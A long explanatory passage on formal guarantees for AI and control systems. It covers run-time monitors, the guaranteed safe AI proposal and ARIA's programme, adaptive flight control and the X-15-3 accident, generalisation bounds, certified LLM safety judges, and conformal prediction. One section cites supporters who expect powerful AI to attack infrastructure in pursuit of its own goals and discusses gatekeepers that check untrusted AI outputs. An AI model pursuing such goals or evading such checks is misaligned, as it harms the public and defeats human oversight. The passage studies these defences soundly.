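Nobody has proved that the network meets the requirement, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose checking its estimates during use with a simple program called a run-time monitor. The monitor cannot compare the estimates with the aircraft's true position, which is unavailable to the system, so it has to use a stricter requirement that refers only to the sequence of estimates. They measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and calculated how often it would break this stricter requirement. On a long enough run, it almost certainly would. An aircraft with such a monitor would need a safe response to these violations, such as stopping, and might use it often.

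The guarantee also depends heavily on the model of the aircraft. In the model, the aircraft starts on the centre line and each command has exactly one result, so the monitor can calculate the aircraft's position from the commands alone. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind or a wet surface could move the aircraft away from that position, and the proof would no longer apply.

### No formula for a pedestrian

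The taxiway requirements are easy to write down because they concern distances and angles. A requirement for a car's vision system might be that it detects every pedestrian, but nobody can write a formula that picks out all the images containing a pedestrian. Developers train a network on labelled examples because they lack such a formula.

Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from a photograph that a person has already labelled. The permitted changes are usually to individual colour values, which have little to do with how scenes vary on a road. One set of competition problems instead uses real camera movements in a room, but these are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

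Another approach uses a second network that generates images. In one set of problems, this network receives a distance and four numbers representing other features of the scene, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The tool then tries to prove that the network under test estimates the distance correctly for every picture generated from a given range of inputs. With only five inputs, the whole range is small enough to search. The proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, so if it never draws a vehicle in fog, the proof does not cover fog. Testing is again needed to check whether the generator represents real roads well enough.

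### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of proof, which they called guaranteed safe AI. They intended it for systems with a high degree of autonomy or general intelligence, and for those used in safety-critical settings. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

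In the taxiway example, the model of the controller and aircraft is the world model, the limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees are the specification, and the program that searches for unsafe states is the verifier. For more complicated systems, the specification might limit the probability of harm. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on that probability relative to doing nothing.

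The proposal does not necessarily require anyone to understand how a large AI model works internally. An untrusted model could design a controller or write a program and supply a proof with it, and a small trusted checker would accept or reject the proof. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one is usually much easier. Developers could also pair a complex controller with a monitor and a simple backup, and prove that the combination is safe.

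Critics focus on the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather spend the time working out directly which threats matter. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is extremely sceptical that such methods will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules, collecting accurate enough data about a particular situation would be very difficult.

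Supporters accept many of these difficulties but still favour proofs. They expect powerful AI systems to attack infrastructure, either for criminals or in pursuit of their own goals, and think that only proofs can rule out every attack of a given kind. They also expect AI to become much better at mathematics, which would make past experience a poor guide to how much work verification takes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, answers both critics.

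The prediction about mathematics has come true. AI agents have produced proofs about the xv6 operating system and of Fermat's Last Theorem. Verification now takes much less work, but this does little to answer the objection about the world model. A better prover can derive more from a model of the human body, for instance, but it cannot establish whether the model is right.

The objection is weaker for software and computer chips, because people designed them to follow exact rules. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence programme in which verified components, such as the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

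### A British programme changes course

The largest test of these ideas so far is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. It started in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and healthcare with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to release powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that check the AI's outputs against a specification before those outputs take effect.

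The programme has since dropped much of this plan, which had set aside £18 million for training AI models to produce world models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably learn most of these skills anyway. He had thought it more likely than not that he would fund none of the applicants, and the agency cancelled the competition shortly before it closed. The money went into software tools for writing and checking proofs.

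ARIA also cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, an assumption that ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes as falsified. By May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over as director, also considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and had made protecting society's infrastructure the main aim.

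These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, not a failure to build world models. So the change of course does not show that the critics were right, although it does move the work to the area where their main objection is weakest. ARIA allowed the physical projects it had already funded to finish. One of them, on the supply of medicines, gives an idea of the work involved in building a world model. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before building mathematical models of how it works.

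Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, several teams are still working on the underlying theory, including one at Oxford studying how to certify AI agents acting in the world. For now, the agency is paying teams to verify the most ambitious security-critical systems they can. Its 2026 call for proposals also offered other teams money to attack the results.

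## Guarantees from control theory for systems that adapt while running

The proofs in the previous section apply to networks whose weights stay fixed. A controller that retunes itself in flight changes its settings, but usually by a fixed rule. Engineers can analyse that rule together with the machine being controlled, and for some rules they can prove limits on how the combined system will behave.

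### The MIT rule

An aircraft responds very differently to its controls in thick air and in thin air, so an autopilot with constant settings suits only part of its range of speeds and heights. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe a remedy published in 1958 and later known as the MIT rule. The designer writes down a reference model, which is a simple formula for how the aircraft ought to respond to a command. The controller measures the tracking error *e*, the difference between the aircraft's response and the model's, and uses it to adjust its own setting *θ*:

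*θ*′ = −*g* *e* (∂*e*/∂*θ*)

The dash means a rate of change over time, and *g* sets the speed of adaptation. The last factor is how much the error would change for a small change in the setting. The rule is gradient descent on *e*²/2, so it moves the setting in the direction that should reduce the squared error. Developers train neural networks on much the same principle.

Engineers soon found that the rule could make a system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. Suppose a setting is 1 too high, and each second the controller subtracts the measured excess from it. With an up-to-date measurement, the setting is right after one step, but with a measurement that is one second old, the excess cycles through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever. Any stronger correction makes the swings grow.

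The strength of the correction also depends on the size of the pilot's commands. In a simple linear system, doubling the command doubles both the error and the error's sensitivity to the setting, so the setting changes four times as fast. A controller that worked well in gentle test flights could therefore become unstable in a sharp manoeuvre.

### Choosing the rule to fit the proof

In the 1960s several researchers reversed the order of design, first choosing a quantity that should shrink and then looking for an adaptation rule that would make it shrink. The method goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, and the quantity is called a Lyapunov function. It resembles the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction, which is never negative and never increases, so the marble cannot climb higher than its starting energy allows.

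The simplest case has one quantity to control, *x*, such as an aircraft's rate of roll. It changes according to *x*′ = *ax* + *u*, where *u* is the control and *a* is a constant unknown to the designer. If *a* is positive, any deviation of *x* from zero grows without limit unless the controller acts. The reference model is *x*ₘ′ = −*mx*ₘ + *r*, where *r* is the command and *m* is a positive number that sets how quickly the response should settle.

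The controller applies *u* = *kx* + *r*, with an adjustable setting *k*. The system then follows *x*′ = (*a* + *k*)*x* + *r*, which matches the model exactly if *k* = −*a* − *m*. Because *a* is unknown, the designer cannot calculate this ideal value. Let *d* = *k* + *a* + *m* be the gap between the setting and its ideal value, and let *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ be the tracking error. Subtracting the model's equation from the system's gives

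*e*′ = −*me* + *dx*

The first term shrinks the error, but the second can enlarge it as long as there is a gap. Now take the function

*V* = *e*²/2 + *d*²/(2*g*)

which combines the error with the gap. Its rate of change is *ee*′ + *dd*′/*g*, or −*me*² + *dex* + *dk*′/*g*, since *d* and *k* change at the same rate. The designer is free to choose *k*′, and the choice *k*′ = −*gex* makes the last two terms cancel. What remains is *V*′ = −*me*², which is never positive. The controller can calculate *gex* from its own measurements, so it can follow this rule without ever knowing *a*.

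For example, let *a* = 1, *m* = 2 and *g* = 1, so the ideal setting is −3. Suppose the system starts with *x* = 1, *k* = 0, no command and the model at rest. The equations then have an exact solution, in which *x*² + (1 + *k*)² always equals 2.

| Setting *k* | Growth rate *a* + *k* | State *x* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.41 | 3 |
| −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2.41 | −1.41 | 0 (approached, never quite reached) | 0.17 |

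The state moves the wrong way at first, because the controller starts with no feedback and the system is unstable. *V* falls throughout from its starting value of 5, so neither *e* nor *d* can ever exceed √10 (about 3.2) in size. An engineer can calculate this limit before switching the controller on, given a range for *a*.

If the command is bounded, then so are the state, the setting and the control, and the error tends to zero. *V* falls at a rate of 2*e*² and can fall by at most 5 in total, so the integral of *e*² over all future time is at most 2.5. The error's rate of change is also bounded, so the error cannot keep returning in ever shorter bursts. The argument holds for every constant *a*, and it establishes the kind of general property that Wilkinson and colleagues wanted engineers to specify for adaptive controllers.

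The argument does not show that *k* reaches its ideal value. In the example, *k* stops at −2.41 instead of −3 because the state *x* has decayed to zero, leaving the controller nothing to learn from. A steady nonzero command would keep *x* away from zero and bring *k* to −3. If the designer also did not know how strongly the control acts, the controller would have two settings to learn, and many pairs would produce the right response to a steady command. To find the right pair, the controller needs a command that varies enough to tell them apart, a condition engineers call persistent excitation.

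The argument also does not establish how soon the error will become small. It assumes that *a* stays constant, the equation for *x* is complete, the controller measures *x* exactly and without delay, and the machine receives all the control specified by the formula.

### Rohrs's counterexample

By the end of the 1970s researchers had proved similar theorems for much larger systems. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues then examined the effect of leaving something out of the equations in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982). All the proofs assumed that the designer knew the machine's relative degree, a number that determines how far its response lags behind very fast inputs. Real machines always have extra lag from bending parts, actuators and small delays, and engineers cannot model all of it.

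The best-known example from this work has three parts. In the formulas, *s* means taking the rate of change, so 2/(*s* + 1) describes a machine whose output *y* and input *u* obey *y*′ = −*y* + 2*u*. The figures come from *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013).

| Part | Transfer function | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine as the designer models it | 2/(*s* + 1) | Settles in a few seconds |
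| Part missing from the model | 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229) | Passes slow signals almost unchanged, delays and weakens fast ones |
| Reference model | 3/(*s* + 3) | Settles three times as fast as the machine |

The missing part settles about 15 times as fast as the machine, so it seems safe to ignore. The ideal feedback setting is −1. If an engineer fixed the feedback there, the complete system would be stable and would stay so until the feedback was about 17 times as strong, which is a very large margin by the usual standards of control engineering.

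An adaptive controller can use up the margin by itself. Suppose the command is a constant plus a sine wave of 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second). At this frequency the missing part prevents the machine from matching the model, so the error contains a sine wave that never dies out. The adaptation rule multiplies the error by the output, which contains a wave of the same frequency. The product of two such waves generally has a nonzero average, so the setting drifts a little further in the same direction each cycle. Eventually the feedback passes the factor of 17, and the oscillations grow without limit.

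Hussain and colleagues simulated this case with the feedback capped at 16.7. The setting drifted for almost 23 minutes before it reached the cap, so a 20-minute test would have shown no sign of instability. When they removed the cap, the system became unstable. With a slightly larger sine wave at half the frequency, the error stayed below 1 and the feedback never came near the cap. Without analysing the drift, a tester would have had little reason to treat one frequency as more dangerous than the other.

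Disturbances can cause the same drift. Rohrs and his co-authors mention the 60-hertz hum from mains electricity. Even a constant offset can be enough. They concluded that "none of the adaptive algorithms considered can be used with confidence" in practice, because instability was highly likely. Their analysis of how the drift leads to instability was partly heuristic, and they supported it with simulations.

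*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* started a long argument. When it appeared in a journal in 1985, the editor added a commentary by Karl Åström, a leading figure in the field. The earlier theorems were still correct, but their assumptions did not hold for any real machine, and a small departure from those assumptions could remove the guarantee completely instead of weakening it slightly.

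### Limits on adaptation

Researchers responded in two main ways. Some kept the adaptation rule but required commands varied enough to hold the settings near their ideal values. This requirement is awkward for an aircraft, because the pilot may want to fly straight and level. Others changed the rule so that a controller can stop adapting when the error is small enough to be noise, or can continually pull its settings back towards a safe value. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes with regularisation in machine learning, where developers penalise extreme weights during training.

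A third change, called projection, sets a hard limit on the adjustable setting. As the setting approaches the limit, the rule slows its movement towards it, so the setting cannot pass the limit whatever the machine does. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used projection to prove robustness for systems whose states can all be measured, without the usual restriction on the starting state.

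Hussain and colleagues gave a full proof for a system with one main state. The designer must know a range for *a*. The limit must be wide enough to include the ideal setting for every value in that range, and tight enough that the complete system, including the missing part, would be stable with the setting fixed at the limit. In Rohrs's example, any limit between 1 and about 17 stabilises the fixed system. They proved that if the limit meets both requirements and the setting starts within its limits, everything stays bounded for every bounded command and every starting state.

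This guarantee is weaker than the original one because it does not ensure that the error will vanish. In one simulation with a constant command of 10, the setting endlessly cycled between reaching the edge of its range and leaving it. The guaranteed bound can also be very large. With the researchers' own figures for Rohrs's example, their formula limits the state only to more than 20 million times the largest command. The simulated system stayed far below that limit, but a certifier could not use the limit to determine whether a wing will break.

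The designer also needs to know something about the missing part to choose the limit. They can learn this by measuring how the machine responds to fast signals, without writing a full model of it.

### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was an American rocket aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968, at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. In two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the controller's gains, which set how strongly it responded to an error. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, designed before the stability theory of the later 1960s and 1970s.

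NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 worked. High gain makes an aircraft follow its reference model closely, but too much makes it oscillate. The MH-96 raised its gain until the control surfaces trembled slightly, then adjusted it to keep the trembling below a preset level. It did not need measurements of airspeed or altitude. Pilots preferred it to the fixed controllers outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. In a simulator, it kept the aircraft flyable after aerodynamic changes that made flying without it impossible.

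On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took off on the aircraft's 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had required the equipment to pass environmental tests. The aircraft slowly drifted off its heading while ground controllers told Adams he was in good shape. Near the top of the climb, he took direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air, and his responses suggest that he misread an instrument with two display modes.

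The aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. About 30 seconds after Adams first reported the spin, the aircraft came out of it upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they would go. The oscillation lasted 17 seconds before the aircraft started to break up, and Adams was killed. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), it was at that time the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

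Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to loads from this oscillation. They think Adams could probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. They also think ground controllers could very likely have saved the flight by abandoning the mission at the first clear signs of a malfunction.

### Two explanations of the oscillation

In 2008 Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, asked whether a modern controller would have saved the aircraft. They had no flight recordings of the accident, so they built a simulation from published data and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. Under their reconstruction of the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path and entered a spinning dive, while the controller's gain oscillated.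 They then replaced the MH-96 with an adaptive controller whose rule came from a stability proof. With this controller, the simulated aircraft completed the manoeuvre after the same failure almost as well as an undamaged one.

They argued from this that a modern controller would have made every X-15 flight safe, but the simulation supports a much narrower claim. The 80% figure was an assumption, and the simulated MH-96 aircraft did not recover from its spin as the real one did. The replacement controller also measured more of the aircraft's motion and worked alongside a well-designed conventional controller, so the proof cannot explain all of its success. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), by the same three researchers, develops the argument with a controller that allows for limits on how far the control surfaces can move.

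The X-15's tail surfaces could also turn no faster than 26 degrees per second, so a swing from 15 degrees one way to 15 degrees the other took at least 1.15 seconds. If a controller reverses that command every second, the surface is still moving towards the old position when the next one arrives. The delay grows with the size of the swing, so a small oscillation may die out while a large one sustains itself. A test with small movements would not reveal the danger.

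NASA's engineers knew about this problem. In their simulator the aircraft followed small roll commands closely but strayed far from large ones. On two flights it briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll and the demand for pitch had used all their available movement. In each case large, slow signals had saturated the electronics and hidden the trembling that the MH-96 controller relied on, so the controller raised its gain further. The engineers had also added a filter to stop the controller from shaking the tail at its natural frequency, but the filter added still more lag.

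*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) used reconstructed flight data that Dydek and colleagues did not have. In 2017, Orr and Dennehy published a closer analysis of the oscillation in the *Journal of Aircraft*. They found that adaptation was not a cause and blamed filters whose design had ignored the actuators' rate limit. If they are right, a fixed controller with the same filters and similar gains could also have oscillated. The MH-96's rule for changing its gain did cause trouble on earlier flights, but better evidence now supports the filter explanation for the accident flight.

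### Actuator limits and the proof

The X-15 accident does not contradict the stability theorems, because nobody had proved one for the MH-96. A proof that left out the rate limit would not have covered the final oscillation, even for a modern adaptation rule.

An actuator limit can make the controller in the small example above fail. Suppose the control *u* can never exceed 1.3 in size. When *a* = 1, the state changes at the rate *x* + *u*, so once *x* is above 1.3 it keeps growing whatever the controller does. In the example *x* rose to 1.41, so with this limit the controller could never bring it back down, despite the proof that the error would vanish. The proof's algebra is correct, but it assumes more control than the actuator can supply.

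If an unstable machine has limited actuators, engineers cannot guarantee its safety from every starting state, whatever controller they use. They can at most prove that it is safe within some region, and must then show that it will stay there. Dydek and colleagues calculated how much of the tracking error came from the actuator limits and had the controller adapt only to the rest. Without this correction, an adaptive controller keeps increasing its commands to an actuator that is already at its limit.

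Later theory includes the missing component. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2019) adds a filter to the control path to account for the rate limit and modifies the adaptation rule to work with it. Annaswamy and Lavretsky worked on both this design and the X-15 simulations. The paper's results still depend on the model including every component that matters.

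### A neural network in an F-15

NASA later tested adaptive control on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. Its Intelligent Flight Control System used a conventional method to calculate control commands from a mathematical model of the aircraft, and a neural network added corrections. The network's weights kept changing during flight to reduce the remaining error. NASA hoped such a system would help pilots control a damaged aircraft.

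The engineers imitated damage by locking one of the two horizontal tail surfaces in flight, and asked pilots to fly in formation. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that with adaptation switched on, the aircraft's pitch response generally improved, but pilots tended to set off an oscillation in roll. In this kind of oscillation, pilot and aircraft each respond late to the other, so the corrections make the motion worse.

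In formation flying, the pilot's command depends on what the aircraft has just done, and a change in the aircraft's response changes the pilot's behaviour too. The pilot was therefore part of the loop, but a proof that the aircraft will follow its reference model treats the pilot's command as an outside input. NASA went on to fly other adaptive controllers on an F/A-18, in a series of flights that ended in January 2011.

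### What certification still lacked

In 2008 Stephen Jacklin, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, listed the obstacles to approving adaptive flight controllers in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*. Commercial aircraft used controllers that looked up their settings in tables, but none that learned in flight. Applicants for approval had no agreed plan or guide to follow. Engineers lacked adequate tools for analysing whether an adaptive controller would remain stable and how quickly it would converge, and they had no accepted measures of how well it should perform outside normal flight conditions.

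For a fixed linear controller, engineers can calculate how much stronger the feedback could become before the system went unstable, called the gain margin, and how much extra delay the system could tolerate. These margins give a regulator some protection against errors in the model. The standard calculations do not apply while an adaptive controller is changing its settings. Rohrs's example had a gain margin of 17 at its ideal setting and still went unstable, because the controller itself increased the gain.

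Jacklin expected that closing the gaps would take better simulation, methods for determining convergence rates, formal software analysis and programs that monitor the controller in flight. A stability proof would provide only part of this. It can show that the error will eventually vanish, but not how soon, and a passenger aircraft needs the error to become small within seconds.

Orr and VanZwieten add the practical objection that many adaptive controllers, though mathematically rigorous, look like a "black box" to cautious engineers, and that some need complicated software that brings its own risks. Their alternative, designed for NASA's Space Launch System rocket, keeps a conventional fixed controller and adapts only its overall gain, within preset limits. It raises the gain if the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it if the control signal begins to oscillate.

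NASA tested this algorithm on an F/A-18, after installing a filter that made the airframe prone to large oscillations. The algorithm suppressed them, which no adaptive controller had done before on a crewed aircraft in flight. NASA made the algorithm part of the rocket's flight control system, and the rocket first flew in November 2022. Like the MH-96, the algorithm monitors oscillation, but in ordinary conditions the fixed controller provides nearly all of the control, and engineers can calculate its margins in the usual way.

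Civil aviation has moved more slowly. The FAA assumes that behaviour is verified in advance. An adaptive controller with narrow limits fits that premise better than one allowed to change freely, because engineers can at least analyse the range of settings it could reach.

### Stability proofs with neural networks

The controller derived earlier had to learn one unknown number. Designers use neural networks when they do not know the form of the equation either. Suppose *x*′ = *f*(*x*) + *u*, where *f* is an unknown curve. A network with adjustable weights can approximate *f*, and the same cancellation gives a rule for changing the weights. In the simplest version, only the last layer's weights change.

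The approximation always leaves some error, *δ*, so the rate of change of *V* becomes −*me*² + *eδ*. If *m* = 2 and *δ* never exceeds 0.1 in size, *V* falls whenever the tracking error is above 0.05. The controller can reduce the tracking error to about 0.05, but not necessarily to zero. Below that level, *V* may rise and the weights may drift, as in Rohrs's example, so the designer needs projection or a similar limit.

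The figure of 0.1 also has to hold wherever the system may go, so the proof must show that the system stays in the region where the approximation is good. Also adapting the inner layers is harder because the output no longer depends linearly on the weights. Researchers have derived rules for this case, with extra terms to account for the nonlinearity.

Other recent work applies Lyapunov's method to networks that stay fixed in use. One network is the controller and another is the Lyapunov function. Training adjusts both until the function appears to fall along every path, and a verifier then tries to prove that it does. In 2025 Haoyu Li, Xiangru Zhong, Bin Hu and Huan Zhang extended α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 competition described in the previous section, to check this condition for systems that change continuously. Their training method also produced much larger regions of proven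 stability than earlier methods did.

For a fixed network, the verifier can check every state in a region because both networks and the equations of motion are known. An adaptive controller is meant for a machine whose equations are partly unknown, so no tool can calculate the size of *δ* from the network alone. Engineers have to estimate it from measurements and from what they know about how sharply *f* can change.

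## Mathematical theories of what training produces

The stability proofs in the previous section start from equations for the machine. For a trained network, engineers know other things exactly: the architecture, the training examples, the measure of error that training reduces, and the rule for adjusting the weights. Mathematicians have tried to deduce from these how the finished network will behave on new inputs. Most of their results concern the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new inputs and its error on the training examples.

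### A bound for a list of candidates

Suppose a developer lists *M* functions before seeing any data. Training then picks the one with the fewest errors on *n* examples drawn independently and at random from the conditions of use.

For a single function chosen before the examples are seen, the examples are a random test. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the chance of the function's true error rate exceeding its error rate on *n* examples by more than *ε* is at most exp(−2*nε*²).

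Training does not choose in advance, however. It picks whichever function did best, and that function may have been lucky. If 1,000 functions answer ten yes-or-no questions at random, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. The simplest way to allow for luck is to add up the chances for all the functions on the list, a step called the union bound. The chance that any of them has a gap larger than *ε* is then at most *M* exp(−2*nε*²). Setting this to 5% and solving for *ε* gives

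*ε* = √((ln *M* + ln 20)/(2*n*))

With 95% confidence, the gap is no larger than *ε* for whichever function training picks. These are the limits for 50,000 examples.

| Candidate functions | Bits needed to pick one out | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1 million | 20 | 1.3 |
| Every setting of 1,000 weights, at 32 bits each | 32,000 | 47 |
| Every setting of 1.65 million weights | 53 million | 1,900 |

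An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the developer learns nothing from the last row. Statisticians call such a bound vacuous. Even with one bit per weight, the limit would be about 340 points. A network with 1.65 million weights is also tiny by present standards.

### Networks that memorise random labels

The last row describes a real network, a small version of Google's Inception. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained it on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. It labelled 100% of them correctly and 86% of new ones, a gap of 14 points.

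One possible explanation was that training can reach only a small, simple part of the enormous list. To test this, the researchers replaced every training label with a random one and trained the network again. It still learned all 50,000 labels, but it classified only 9.78% of new photographs correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes. A larger version learned 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

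The architecture, size and training method were the same in both runs, but the gap grew from 14 points to 90. A bound that depends only on those features must cover both cases, so it must be at least 90 points. This ruled out several standard explanations, including Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. These networks score close to the maximum on it. Regularisation, such as penalties on extreme weights, did not explain the difference either, because networks generalised fairly well without it and some memorised random labels even when it was used.

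The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that proving training will reduce the error on its examples may reveal nothing about new cases, because training also succeeds on random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the remaining puzzle of why the networks generalise well on natural data when they are evidently not confined to simple functions.

### Shorter descriptions give tighter bounds

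A bound can escape this problem if it depends on the particular function that training found. The argument above gives every candidate an equal share of the 5% chance of being misled. The developer can instead give larger shares to some candidates, as long as they fix the shares before seeing the data. A common choice gives a function that takes *L* bits to describe a share proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. The limit becomes

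*ε* = √((*L* ln 2 + ln 20)/(2*n*))

so a network that compresses well gets a tighter bound, however many weights it has. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to probability distributions over functions, and compare the distribution after training with one fixed beforehand.

With 50,000 examples, limiting the gap to ten points requires a description no longer than about 1,440 bits, the size of 45 ordinary weights. A network that has memorised random labels cannot have one that short, because anyone with the network and the photographs could recover all the labels, which contain about 166,000 bits. With a description of that length, the limit exceeds 100 points, as it should for a network that learned nothing useful.

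Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound on a neural network's error in 2017. By 2022, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), compression had produced an error bound of 40.9% for a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, compared with an error rate of 99.9% for random guessing.

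### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Researchers measure its prediction error, called loss, in nats. A loss of *x* nats is the same as guessing at random among e*ˣ* tokens, so guessing among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) works through a typical case with 20 training tokens per weight and weights compressed to three bits each. The training loss is about 2, equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The loss on new tokens is at most 1.8 higher, which gives a loose but far from vacuous limit of 3.8, equivalent to choosing among 45.

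The tokens in a document are not independent, so the bound covers only how well the model would predict if the preceding text stayed fixed and the next token were drawn again. It does not cover new documents. Earlier researchers had counted each document as one example. Language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, so non-vacuous bounds under that approach required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded their performance.

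In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found a much shorter description of a trained model. A student model generates candidate training passages by a random process that anyone can repeat, and a teacher model trained on real data selects one for the student to learn from. Rebuilding the student requires only the list of selections, and each selection takes few bits to record when the two models nearly agree.

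This brings the description down to about one bit per weight. With that figure, Finzi and colleagues' formula gives a gap of about 0.7 nats instead of 1.8, so a model with a training loss of 2 would do no worse than choosing at random among 15 tokens. The bound also tightens as models and their training data grow together, because the description grows more slowly than the number of weights. When the researchers trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was tightest after about one pass and then loosened, which fits the known tendency of such models to start memorising.

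The guarantee applies to the student, not to a model trained in the ordinary way. The theorem requires only that a short description of the student exists, so nobody needs to write it out, which could take impractically long.

### A certificate for a safety judge

Developers often use one language model to judge whether another's replies are safe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify such judges by counting only the bits that the final stage of training adds. They treat the model from before that stage as fixed in advance, which is valid only if that model did not depend on the examples used for the certificate.

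In their most extreme case, they adapted a model with eight billion weights by changing one number in each of its 32 layers. The change takes 80 bits, with two bits for each number and 16 for a common scale. The formula above then limits the gap to about 20 points with 792 examples and about one point with 300,000.

On BeaverTails, a collection of some 300,000 labelled prompts and replies, the certified error limits for five judges ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. LoRA, the usual adaptation method, takes between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe and gave a limit of 100%, which guarantees nothing. Using the shorter description raised the error rate on test data by 2.1 to 6.7 points. With so many examples, the gap between the certified limit and the observed error is small, so most of the certified error consists of mistakes the judges actually make, which a better bound would not remove.

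An ordinary test can give a comparable guarantee. Holding out 30,000 of the BeaverTails examples would limit the gap to 0.7 points for a network of any size, and holding out 200 of the 792 examples would limit it to about nine points. Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data can be scarce, and that a held-out test does not show which features of a model make it generalise. Their results suggest that the complexity of the adaptation matters more than the size of the original model.

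The certificate also requires the judged model, its instructions and its users' prompts to keep coming from the same source, so a developer who changes the system prompt must recalculate it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to models that learn from automatic grading of their own answers, again counting only what the last stage of training changed.

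### Conformal prediction

A classifier can also report its uncertainty by returning a set of labels instead of one. The National Academies describe conformal prediction, which guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 99%. A clear photograph of a fox squirrel might get a single label, while an unclear photograph might get several.

The developer first sets aside, say, 999 labelled cases that the classifier has not trained on. Each case's score is one minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label, so a high score marks a bad mistake. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 990th smallest as a threshold. For a new case, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.93, for example, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 7%.

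The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 999, its correct label is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 99% chance that it is among the lowest 990. This holds for any classifier, although a poor one produces longer lists.

It does assume that the new case could equally well have been one of the calibration cases, a condition called exchangeability. The 99% is also an average, so it changes with the mix of cases, like the error rate of the day-and-night vision system described earlier. If the sets contain the correct label for 99.9% of daytime images but only 90.9% of night-time ones, the overall figure is 99% when a tenth of the images are taken at night and 95.4% when half are.

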